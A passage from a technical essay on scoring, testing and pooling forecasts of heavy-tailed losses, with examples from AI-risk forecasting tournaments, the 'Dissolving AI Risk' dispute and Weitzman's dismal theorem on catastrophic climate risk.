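Ólafsdóttir and colleagues address a different weakness of the CRPS, which gives more weight to cases where the outcome is more uncertain. If one forecast concerns a bank and another a small firm whose possible losses are a thousand times smaller, the same proportional error counts a thousand times as much for the bank. An insurer may want this, but it means that results for a few large organisations determine which forecaster ranks higher. The logarithmic score doesn't have this property, but it requires a density. For evaluators who can't compute one, they developed a scaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS, which divides by the forecast's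 own spread above the threshold and adds a logarithmic penalty for spread. They tested it on water levels in the Great Lakes, extreme rainfall in the northeastern United States and air pollution in Italy. The scaling corrects for differences in size between cases, but it doesn't limit the effect of an unexpectedly large outcome, because the score still grows in proportion to the outcome.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger instead change what the evaluator scores. They take the k largest losses, divide each by the next largest loss after them, and score these ratios against the Pareto tail that each forecast implies. With the logarithmic score, a ratio r costs a forecast with tail index α

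−ln α + (α + 1) ln r.

The threshold rises as the record grows, so the ratios come from further out in the tail, where only the tail index matters. The method therefore avoids Brehmer and Strokorb's result, which concerns scores for a whole distribution.

Scoring the five losses above $10 million from the section on estimation the same way, with $10 million as the threshold, gives an average of 1.50 for α = 1.5 and 1.75 for α = 2.5. The heavier tail scores better, but the gap of 0.25 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.3. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger's simulations confirm that small samples are not enough to identify the right tail index reliably. They drew samples from two heavy-tailed distributions with a tail index of 1 and used the score to choose among 1.25, 1, 0.83 and 0.67. With 1,000 observations, this did not reliably pick the right index at any threshold. With 100,000, it picked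 the right index in all 100 trials for one distribution, but for the other it did so consistently only when the evaluator kept just the largest values, a small share of the sample.

### Testing whether one forecaster is better

One forecaster can score better than another by luck, even when the scoring rule is proper. Economists usually test for this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes as hugely popular. The evaluator computes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each case, averages the differences, and divides by the estimated standard error of that average. If the result is beyond ±1.96, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the forecasters are equally good, with a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true.

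The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem and so assumes that the score differences have finite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that when their variance is infinite, the test statistic approaches the ratio of two dependent quantities built from stable laws. The distribution of that ratio can be lopsided, and collecting more data does not make it normal.

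They measured how often the test wrongly rejects by simulating 10,000 trials for each setting. Each score difference equalled half the previous one plus a random shock from a stable distribution. The true average difference was zero, so every rejection was a mistake. When the shocks were symmetric, the test wrongly rejected in 3% to 8% of trials, which is tolerable. The table gives the error rates when 90% of the extreme shocks had the same sign.

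| Tail index of the differences | Standard test, 1,000 cases | Standard test, 100,000 cases | Subsampling, 1,000 cases | Subsampling, 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The errors favor forecasters who make rare but enormous mistakes. Suppose one forecaster usually does slightly better than a rival but occasionally fails enormously, so that the two are equal in the long run. Most records contain too few of these failures, so the forecaster looks better on average. The estimated standard error is also too small, because the failures would have supplied most of the variance. The test then shows a significant advantage for this forecaster, even though the two are equally good.

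Frederiksen and colleagues' remedy, subsampling, lets the data supply the critical values.

1. Divide the sum of the differences by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Compute the same ratio for every run of b consecutive cases, where b is about 1.5 times the square root of the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, b is 47.
3. Reject equality if the ratio for the whole record lies outside the middle 95% of the ratios for the runs.

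The method doesn't require an estimate of the tail index and remains valid when the variance is finite. The last two columns of the table show that it works well at an index of 1.5 but poorly at 1.1, even with 1,000 cases. If the index is below 1, the average difference doesn't exist and the test almost never detects a difference. For that case, Frederiksen and colleagues offer a modified statistic, the ratio multiplied by the average absolute difference.

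They applied both tests to the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. Ten methods forecast the 5% quantile of each day's return, a standard measure of risk in banking, and they scored the forecasts by quantile loss on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. The difference between two methods' losses would be limited if their forecasts were fixed, but these forecasts moved with the market's volatility, and the gaps between them were heavy-tailed too. For one pair of methods, the estimated tail index of the loss differences was about 1.5, and 86% of the extreme differences went against the same method.

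One volatility model beat all nine rivals on the standard test, but its lead over the three simplest methods, which use only the returns from the last 125, 250 or 500 days, was not significant under subsampling. Against the 500-day method, the standard statistic was 3.76, well above the 1.96 needed for significance, while the subsampling ratio was 5.23, below its upper limit of 6.29. The simple methods may still be worse. The runs in step 2 contain any real advantage along with the noise, which raises the limit, and the simple methods made most of the very large errors.

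An evaluator who can choose the score can avoid infinite variance more easily by using the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Differences between two forecasters' Brier scores can't exceed 1, and differences between their logarithmic scores have finite variance when the forecasts are power laws. In both cases, the standard test for comparing forecasters is valid in large samples.

### What a track record on AI questions can establish

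The largest public test of people who forecast AI so far is a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants disagreed widely about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

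The groups of forecasters were not equally accurate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
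| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All three results depended on how fast language models improved in the same few years, so they are closer to a single observation, which the experts' forecasts made 2 to 3.5 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. Multiplying the probabilities for the three results would give a factor of 17, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

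This is decent evidence about who better understood the pace of AI capabilities between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 38 independent events whose true chance was 5%, there would be a 14% chance that none of them happened, in which case the forecaster would look well calibrated.

A forecasting record can become informative quickly for losses of moderate size. Suppose forecasters are asked whether any incident in a year will cost more than $100 million. In the running example with 1,000 incidents a year, if one does, the evidence favours α = 1.5 over α = 2.5 by a factor of 63. If none does, it favours α = 2.5 by a factor of 2.7. Questions like this are worth asking because they can produce strong evidence against a forecast within a year or two. However, they test the tail only up to about the highest threshold that losses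 have crossed, and only while AI systems and their uses stay similar enough for last year's incidents to bear on next year's.

Ten years without extinction would barely help settle the disagreement about extinction risk. If the risk is the same every year, that evidence would favour the more sceptical superforecasters, who put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%, over the more worried AI experts, who put it at 12%, by a factor of only 1.016. An evaluator would have to judge those forecasts by their reasoning, or by nearer-term events on which the two groups' forecasts differ.

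## Combining several forecasts

It will take decades to learn from track records which forecasters understand the extreme risks of AI, so anyone who needs a probability today has to combine forecasts that may differ by a factor of 100. The common rules for combining forecasts give similar results for ordinary losses but very different results for rare ones.

### Averaging single guesses

Suppose nine experts guess how much AI incidents will cost the world in some future year, and their guesses are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5, $8, $15, $40 and $900 billion. The arithmetic mean is $109 billion, more than eight of the nine guesses, because the largest guess contributes $100 billion. The table shows five ways of averaging the guesses, and what each would give if the largest guess were ten times as large.

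| Method | Largest guess $900bn | Largest guess $9,000bn |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $109bn | $1,009bn |
| Median | $5bn | $5bn |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | $11bn | $11bn |
| Geometric mean | $9.3bn | $12bn |
| Median-of-means, three groups of three | $4bn to $21bn | $4bn to $21bn |

The arithmetic mean estimates the average guess of a very large group of similar experts. If the guesses have a power-law tail with an index of 1 or below, that average is infinite, and the mean of the guesses collected depends mostly on the largest one. The median estimates the typical guess and stays stable as long as fewer than half of the experts are badly wrong. The trimmed mean estimates the average of the middle guesses, on the assumption that the extreme ones are mistakes.

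The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back to dollars. It assumes that errors are proportional, so an expert is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. In that case, it estimates the same value as the median. Ordinary error bars work for the logarithms even when the guesses have infinite variance, but a single guess of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

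The median-of-means splits the guesses at random into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Like the arithmetic mean, it estimates the mean and needs that mean to be finite, but one extreme guess can distort only one group's average. The result depends heavily on the random grouping when there are only nine guesses. It is steadier with thousands of observations but tends to be too low. If α is 1.5, the average of a large group falls below the true mean about two times in three, so the median of many group averages usually does too.

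Discounting the largest guess makes sense if the experts are estimating a fixed quantity, because that guess is probably a mistake. If they are estimating the mean of a heavy-tailed loss, the largest guess may come from the only expert who allowed for the tail. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw skewed samples estimated the median fairly accurately but gave estimates of the mean that were too close to the median. This is a reason to ask experts for medians and other quantiles, combine those, and then calculate a mean.

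Song and colleagues' rule for combining medians does not suit heavy-tailed outcomes. It minimises the worst-case squared error for an outcome with a known range. With n experts, it gives a weight of 1/n to the average of their medians and the remaining weight to the midpoint of the range. If ten experts gave medians averaging $1.6 million for an incident that could cost anything up to $1 trillion, the rule would give a forecast of about $450 billion.

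Analysts can also weight forecasters by past accuracy. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that early work chose the weights to minimise mean squared error. When α is 1.5, one incident can dominate the sum of squared errors, so the weights would depend mostly on how close each forecaster came on that incident. *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2015) found few methods designed for heavy-tailed errors and proposed one that models them with Student's t-distribution.

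### What each rule does to the tail

Suppose two forecasters agree that no incident costs less than $1 million. One believes that α is 1.5 and the other that it is 3, and their forecasts get equal weight.

A linear pool averages their probabilities. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) writes the rule directly for exceedance curves. With x in millions of dollars, it gives

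P(X > x) = ½ · x^(−1.5) + ½ · x^(−3).

At $100 million, the second term is a thousandth of the first, and the ratio keeps shrinking as x grows. The pool therefore has the same tail index as its heaviest-tailed member. That member's weight scales the probability of a large loss but does not change the index. Here the weight is one half, so the chance of a loss above $100 million is about half of 1 in 1,000, or 0.05%.

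Quantile averaging starts from a probability p and averages the losses that the two forecasters think an incident will exceed with that probability:

x = ½ · p^(−1/1.5) + ½ · p^(−1/3).

As p shrinks, the first term again outgrows the second, so p is close to (½/x)^1.5 far out in the tail. The tail index is still 1.5, but the scale is halved, as if the heavier-tailed forecaster had set the minimum loss at $0.5 million. At $100 million, solving the equation exactly gives a probability of 0.04%. In general, a weight of w multiplies a forecaster's tail probability by w^α under quantile averaging and by w under a linear pool.

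A logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The two densities are proportional to x^(−2.5) and x^(−4), so the pooled density is proportional to x^(−3.25). This is a Pareto distribution with α = 2.25, the average of 1.5 and 3. Under this distribution, the chance of a loss above $100 million is 0.003%.

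| Forecast | Median | Above $10m | Above $100m | Above $1bn | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | $1.59m | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | infinite |
| α = 3 | $1.26m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | finite |
| Linear pool | $1.38m | 1 in 61 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 63,000 | infinite |
| Quantile averaging | $1.42m | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 86,000 | infinite |
| Logarithmic pool | $1.36m | 1 in 180 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | finite |

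The three pooled medians are within 5% of each other, but the linear pool gives a billion-dollar loss about 90 times the probability that the logarithmic pool does. The logarithmic pool also has a finite variance, although one of the two forecasters thinks the variance is infinite.

If the second forecaster uses a lognormal instead of a power law, the linear pool and quantile averaging still have a tail index of 1.5, while the logarithmic pool has finite moments of every order. The logarithmic pool also assigns zero probability to any outcome that one forecaster rules out. If the second forecaster caps losses at $500 million, the pool gives no probability to larger losses, however likely the first forecaster thinks they are.

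Much of the literature prefers quantile averaging to the linear pool because it is sharper, meaning that it spreads probability less widely. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, explains that the two methods have the same mean but that disagreement between forecasters adds spread to the linear pool. For squared error, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) compares variances, which doesn't help here because both are infinite. With normal distributions, *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) found that quantile averaging generally gives thinner tails than either forecaster's. With power laws, the averaged tail is thinner than the heaviest one only by a constant factor.

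### Why the forecasters disagree

The right rule depends on why the forecasts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives the correct probability for a yes/no question with two sources. If only one source's assumptions apply and nobody knows whose, the correct probability is the average of the two. If the sources have independent evidence and started from the same 50% prior, their odds should be multiplied, so two reports of 80% combine to 94%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes/no question, is exact in narrower cases, such as when both sources exaggerate equally and report log-odds (the logarithms of their odds) twice as large as their evidence justifies.

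Forecasters who disagree about a tail index often hold views that cannot both be right. One may think that AI incidents will stay separate, while the other expects faults in a shared model to hit thousands of companies at once. The linear pool applies in this case, with each forecaster weighted by the probability that they are right about the tail. These weights should change with evidence. A loss of $100 million is 500 times as likely under α = 1.5 as under α = 3, so one such loss should raise the weight on the heavier tail from 50% to 99.8%.

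If the two forecasters instead estimated α from separate records of the same kind of incident, the best estimate comes from combining the records. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021) developed weighted averages of Hill estimates for this purpose in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*. If both records have the same number of losses above the threshold, combining them means averaging 1/α, which gives α = 2 and a 0.01% chance of a loss above $100 million. The geometric average that Daouia and colleagues use for extreme quantiles also gives α = 2 here.

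Combining estimates from several loss records makes sense only if the records have the same tail exponent. With ten large losses in each of two records, exponent estimates of 1.5 and 3 differ by about 1.4 standard errors, so a common exponent is plausible. With fifty in each, the estimates differ by more than three standard errors, and the records probably describe different kinds of incident.

Quantile averaging suits forecasters who agree on the shape of the distribution but make independent errors about its scale. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* shows that the averaged forecast keeps the shape they agree on. If both forecasters believe α is 1.5 but one puts the minimum loss at $0.5 million and the other at $2 million, the averaged forecast has α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1.25 million. It gives a 1 in 720 chance of a loss above $100 million, against 1 in 630 for the linear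 pool, so the choice between the two methods matters little when the forecasters agree on α.

When forecasters hold different evidence, a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is usually too wide, because pooling tends to increase the spread, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) found. Quantile averaging can give a forecast that is too narrow if the individual forecasts are already too narrow. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) addresses this with a family of averages between the linear pool and quantile averaging. For AI losses, forecasters seem more likely to be overconfident about the tail than underconfident, so a pool that is somewhat too wide is the safer error.

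The best argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is consistent under updating. If all the forecasters learn the same new fact, pooling first and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. This does not show that the average of two tail indices is a good estimate of the true one. If the true index is either 1.5 or 3, the average of 2.25 is certainly wrong.

The rules also differ on events that may never happen. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AI will eventually outperform humans at all tasks, and another gives a 30% chance that it never will. With equal weights, a linear pool gives "never" a 15% chance. Quantile averaging gives it 30%, because the average of a finite wait and an infinite one is infinite. A logarithmic pool gives it 0%, because the first forecaster ruled it out.

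The main weakness of the linear pool is that one careless forecaster can determine the tail. If 19 forecasters believe α is 3 and one believes it is 0.7, the pooled mean is infinite and the pooled chance of a loss above $100 million is about 1 in 500, although the other 19 put it at 1 in a million. Taking the median probability at each threshold would ignore the dissenter, even if that forecaster had the best argument. It is better to examine the dissenter's argument, weight the forecast accordingly, and publish each forecaster's tail index beside the pool.

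Weather forecasters who issue warnings sometimes want to give more weight to forecasts that disagree with the majority. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) combines the runs of an AI weather model using a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum and so gives more influence to runs that predict an extreme. The result is a score for triggering an alarm, not a probability.

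### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. It estimated about a 15% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if advanced AI were invented, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its plans. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimated the chance at 1.6%.

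The essay uses six steps, adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. For example, aligned systems must be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a misaligned system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. The essayist asked 42 people for the probability of each step given the ones before it, then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six.

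Multiplying the six steps makes the results lopsided, because one low answer is enough to produce a low result, while a high result requires all six answers to be fairly high. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give about 1.3%. More than half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, but about 5% of them were at 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 9.7%, so the choice of average decided whether the result was below the Future Fund's 3%.

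Critics objected that the essay treats the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk. If so, the laws of probability fix the answer:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) · P(catastrophe in that world).

This is an arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two bags, and 1% of the balls in one bag are red, compared with 50% in the other. The chance of drawing a red ball is 25.5%, which is the frequency anyone would see after repeating the experiment many times. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and someone who offered bets at that price would lose money. The essay's figures also rule out 1.6% on this reading, since the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

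The essay concedes that readers could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and argues that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. The distribution does matter, because a funder would prepare differently for a 1% risk than for a 50% risk and could gain a lot by finding out which one it faces. But until it finds out, its probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the distribution.

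The geometric mean is easier to defend if the 42 answers are competing estimates of a single risk. On 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of 0.116, slightly better than the 0.122 of the average probability. But most of these questions were not about rare catastrophes, where the two averages differ most. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who estimate a probability at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first expert said one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 95,000. Such a large drop is reasonable only if the first expert has overwhelming evidence. An expert who calculates a tiny number from a model has usually left out the chance that the model is wrong.

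The essay's method also assumes that the answers to the six steps are independent. People who consider one step likely may tend to consider the others likely too, in which case mixing their answers makes very low and very high totals too rare. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlations.

### How expert panels pool their answers

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined forecasts by taking separate medians for superforecasters and experts. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, sharing their reasons with teammates and revising their answers. The median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians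 were 2.13% and 12%.

A few extreme answers barely change a median, but the median also doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. Half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3% or more, so their arithmetic mean must be at least 1.5%. The mean could be far higher, because the median would still be 3% if the most worried expert had said 90%. Someone who thinks one of the experts is right, but can't tell which, should use the mean.

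The medians for separate causes also may not sum to the median for the total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes sum to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of the gap may come from causes that the organisers did not ask about separately. But even when the causes are mutually exclusive and the list is complete, only means are guaranteed to add up.

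Whom to include mattered more than which average to use. For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers scored forecasters on how well they predicted other people's answers. Counting only the best fifth on this measure lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 0.38% to 0.088% for superforecasters, and from 3% to 0.24% for experts, of whom only five remained. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they predicted each other more accurately, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

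Newer panels ask forecasters for more than a single probability and repeat their questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes an appendix on estimating pooled distributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify who responds best to new evidence.

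Pooling forecasters' distributions preserves disagreement that a median hides, but the shape that analysts fit to each person's answers determines the tail. Karger and colleagues used normal curves, and a linear pool of normal curves has a light tail even if every respondent expects a power law. The pool also has a finite variance, which analysts can split into the average uncertainty within forecasters and the disagreement between them. This split fails if even one respondent's distribution has infinite variance.

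Other panels seek agreement before pooling their forecasts. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies about AI from 2014 to 2024. If an expert with a heavy-tailed forecast revises it to match a thinner-tailed group view, no pooling rule applied afterward can recover the heavy tail.

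### Extremising and rare events

Extremising means moving a combined probability further from 50%. An analyst averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor γ greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. This helps because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence, and each stays closer to 50% than someone with all the evidence would. With γ = 1.5, a combined probability of 70% becomes 78%.

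The same factor has a far larger effect in the tail. It turns the linear pool's 1 in 2,000 chance of a loss above $100 million into about 1 in 89,000. Small probabilities almost equal their odds, so extremising raises each exceedance probability to the power γ and multiplies the tail index by γ. If an analyst extremised a forecast with α = 1.5 at every threshold, the index would become 2.25 and the variance would change from infinite to finite, without any new evidence about large losses.

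Extremising can also move a tail probability in the wrong direction, because 50% is not a natural starting point for a rare event. Suppose everyone knows that 1 in 10,000 incidents of a certain type costs more than $1 billion. Two analysts with independent evidence about a new incident each raise that chance to 1 in 1,000, so the combined probability should be higher than either report. Tammet and colleagues' formula multiplies the two reported odds and divides by the shared starting odds, which gives about 1 in 100. Extremising with γ = 2, which would be correct if the analysts had started from 50%, gives about 1 in 1,000,000.

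Forecasters of AI disasters also have less independent evidence than the argument for extremising requires. They read the same incident reports and often one another's forecasts. In Tammet and colleagues' simulations, the best extremising factor was 2 when two sources had no evidence in common and 1 (no extremising) when they shared all of it. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, and no single factor removed the whole error.

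Past results can show which value of γ works on ordinary questions, but rarely on tail questions. Suppose a panel answers 500 independent questions about events that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance. There is a 78% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, every increase in γ lowers the forecasts and improves the panel's score, so an analyst who chose γ by past performance would pick the largest value available.

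## Expected value when the average is unstable or missing

A pooled forecast gives the probabilities of different losses. The usual rule for acting on it is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Whether that average exists, and how much we can trust it, depends on the tail index.

### Three ranges of the tail index

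When α is above 2, expected value works as usual. In the running example with α = 2.5, the average of 1,000 incidents is typically within about 3% of the true mean.

When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but is fragile, because α/(α−1) grows very fast as α approaches 1.

| Tail index α | Mean loss | Mean loss if α is really 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $1.67m | $1.69m |
| 1.5 | $3m | $3.2m |
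| 1.2 | $6m | $7.7m |
| 1.1 | $11m | $21m |
| 1.05 | $21m | infinite |

Suppose a company expects 100 incidents a year, and a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would prevent 20 of them. The safeguard pays for itself if the mean loss is above $5 million, which requires α below 1.25. An estimate of 1.25 from 400 large losses has a 95% interval from 1.13 to 1.37. Over that interval, the safeguard's expected savings before its cost range from $174 million to $74 million a year, so even 400 large losses are too few to tell whether it is worth buying.

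The error matters less when it affects both options alike. If a second safeguard that costs the same prevents 30 incidents, it is the better purchase for any α above 1.

When α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite with or without a safeguard that prevents one incident in five, so expected value can't show that the safeguard helps.

Infinite variance alone doesn't refute expected-value reasoning, because calculating an expected value doesn't involve the variance. It does make the sample average and its error bars less reliable. It also rules out any method that subtracts a penalty for variance, as standard portfolio theory does. With α = 1.5, the penalty is infinite, so an investor who followed such a method would pay any price to avoid one incident with a mean cost of $3 million.

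Uncertainty about α can make the mean infinite even when the best estimate is well above 1. An estimate of 1.5 from 100 losses has a standard error of 0.15, which leaves roughly a 1 in 2,300 chance that α is 1 or less. A forecast that averages over the possible values of α then has an infinite mean. This is harmless here because, with a loss ceiling of $1 trillion, the mean at α = 1 is only about $15 million, and a 1 in 2,300 chance of it adds less than $10,000 to the forecast. This uncertainty becomes a serious problem when very large losses matter more than their dollar value suggests.

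### From dollars to utility

Expected value in dollars treats the last million a person owns like the first. Economists usually replace dollars with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the people who live with it. The most common form has constant relative risk aversion:

U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln c when η = 1.

Here c is consumption, meaning what people have to live on, and η measures their aversion to risk. An extra dollar adds c^(−η) to utility. With η = 2, a typical choice, people whose consumption has halved value an extra dollar four times as much as before.

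Let c be consumption as a share of its present level, and let the value of an extra dollar be proportional to c^−η. This value grows without limit as c falls towards zero, so whether its expected value is finite depends on the tail of 1/c, which is 10 when consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level. If 1/c has a power-law tail with index a, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite only if η is below a. For η above 1, expected utility is finite only if η − 1 is below a.

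### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that these conditions can fail for climate change, however much evidence scientists collect. He called this result the "dismal theorem". His argument follows, with today's consumption set to 1.

1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. The value today of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of e^(−ηY).
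2. If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, that average is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. With μ = 0, s = 0.3 and η = 2, it is 1.2.
3. In practice nobody knows s, so an analyst has to estimate it from n observations. The forecast for Y then averages normal curves over every s that the data leave possible, including large ones. For a standard choice of starting beliefs, the result is a Student's t-distribution, whose density falls only as a power of |Y|.
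4. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power. The product eventually grows without limit, and so does the average.

More observations make the power law steeper, but an exponential outgrows any power, so no finite number of observations removes the infinity. In terms of the condition above, 1/c has a tail heavier than any power law, so a is effectively zero.

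The infinity comes from consumption levels far too low for people to survive. With 30 observations, an estimated s of 0.3 and η = 2, the product in step 4 peaks near today's consumption, then falls as consumption drops. It starts to rise again only when consumption is below about one four-millionth of today's.

Weitzman anticipated this objection and put a floor under consumption. He derived the floor from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk of death divided by the size of that risk. If that value is 100 times annual consumption and η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. He thought the value could be far higher for the loss of civilisation, and a value of 1,000 times annual consumption lowers the floor to 0.1%. The floor keeps the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite, but the theorem shows that this value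 grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, and nobody knows how to set the floor.

He saw one legitimate way out, solid prior knowledge that limits the total damage. We have that knowledge when a risk threatens only a small part of a person's or a society's wealth. He thought we lack it for climate change, where he roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

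### The replies

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains that if relative risk aversion is constant, with a coefficient η above 1, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which no society would do. The theorem's result also depends on η, not just on a heavy tail.

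Nordhaus then estimated the tail index from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For all falls above 15%, the index was 4.2, which is high enough that the expected value of an extra dollar is finite for the usual values of η. He concluded that nobody had found evidence of a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

His evidence is weaker for the largest falls. For falls above 70%, the estimated tail index was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that he considered too small because the periods overlap. The worst observations all came from Liberia. With η = 2, an index of 2.4 just meets the condition, and the error is large enough that the true index could fail it. His draft also sets the threshold for infinity one unit of η too high, because it treats the estimated tail index as the exponent of a density.

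In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) challenged the utility function by assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some level of warming. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, one with an exponential tail and one with a power-law tail (α = 4/3). Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. Consumption falls to 1/(1+T) of its original level after T degrees of warming, and relative risk aversion, η, is 2. His formulas give these expected values for the extra unit, where 1 is its value without warming.

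| Warming at which the value stops rising | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| never | 13.0 | infinite |

When the limit is low, the thinner tail justifies more spending than the heavier one because it gives more probability to moderate warming. Pindyck concluded that it is a mistake to focus on whether the tail is fat or thin. But his model also supports Weitzman, because the justified spending stops changing with the exponential tail once the limit passes about 10°C but keeps rising with the power law. The result therefore depends on a limit that Pindyck chose for illustration.

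Pindyck adds that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. A society that would pay 10% of its income to avert any one of twelve catastrophes can't pay 120% to avert them all. If an argument implies that society should spend nearly all its income on averting one risk, it implies the same for every other risk with a similar tail.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and found most of the criticism unconvincing. Some critics pointed out that the theorem concerns only the first unit saved for the future. If a society could guarantee the future an amount s, a further unit would be worth at most s^(−η), so the best amount to save is less than everything. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that such a guarantee is possible, since emissions cuts can't guarantee anything to people in the worst climate.

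He therefore let policy change the odds instead and derived a condition for expected utility to be finite. In a well-known model of climate feedbacks, the tail index of warming is 1. If consumption, c, falls as the square of warming, the tail index of 1/c is 0.5, and expected utility is finite only when η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman had proposed, η must be below 1.15. Most economists use values of η above both limits.

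Millner accepted the objection to the utility function. He suggested functions that resemble constant relative risk aversion at ordinary levels of consumption but stay finite at zero. The value of an extra unit then depends on a parameter ν that sets how bad zero consumption is, and changing ν from 0.001 to 1 changed that value by a factor of about 100 million. Weitzman (2011), answering his critics, wrote that he was more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophe than to technicalities. The replies remove the infinity but do not refute those ideas. Any analysis of a heavy-tailed catastrophe still depends on how bad the analyst assumes the worst outcome to be.

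### What bounded utility changes

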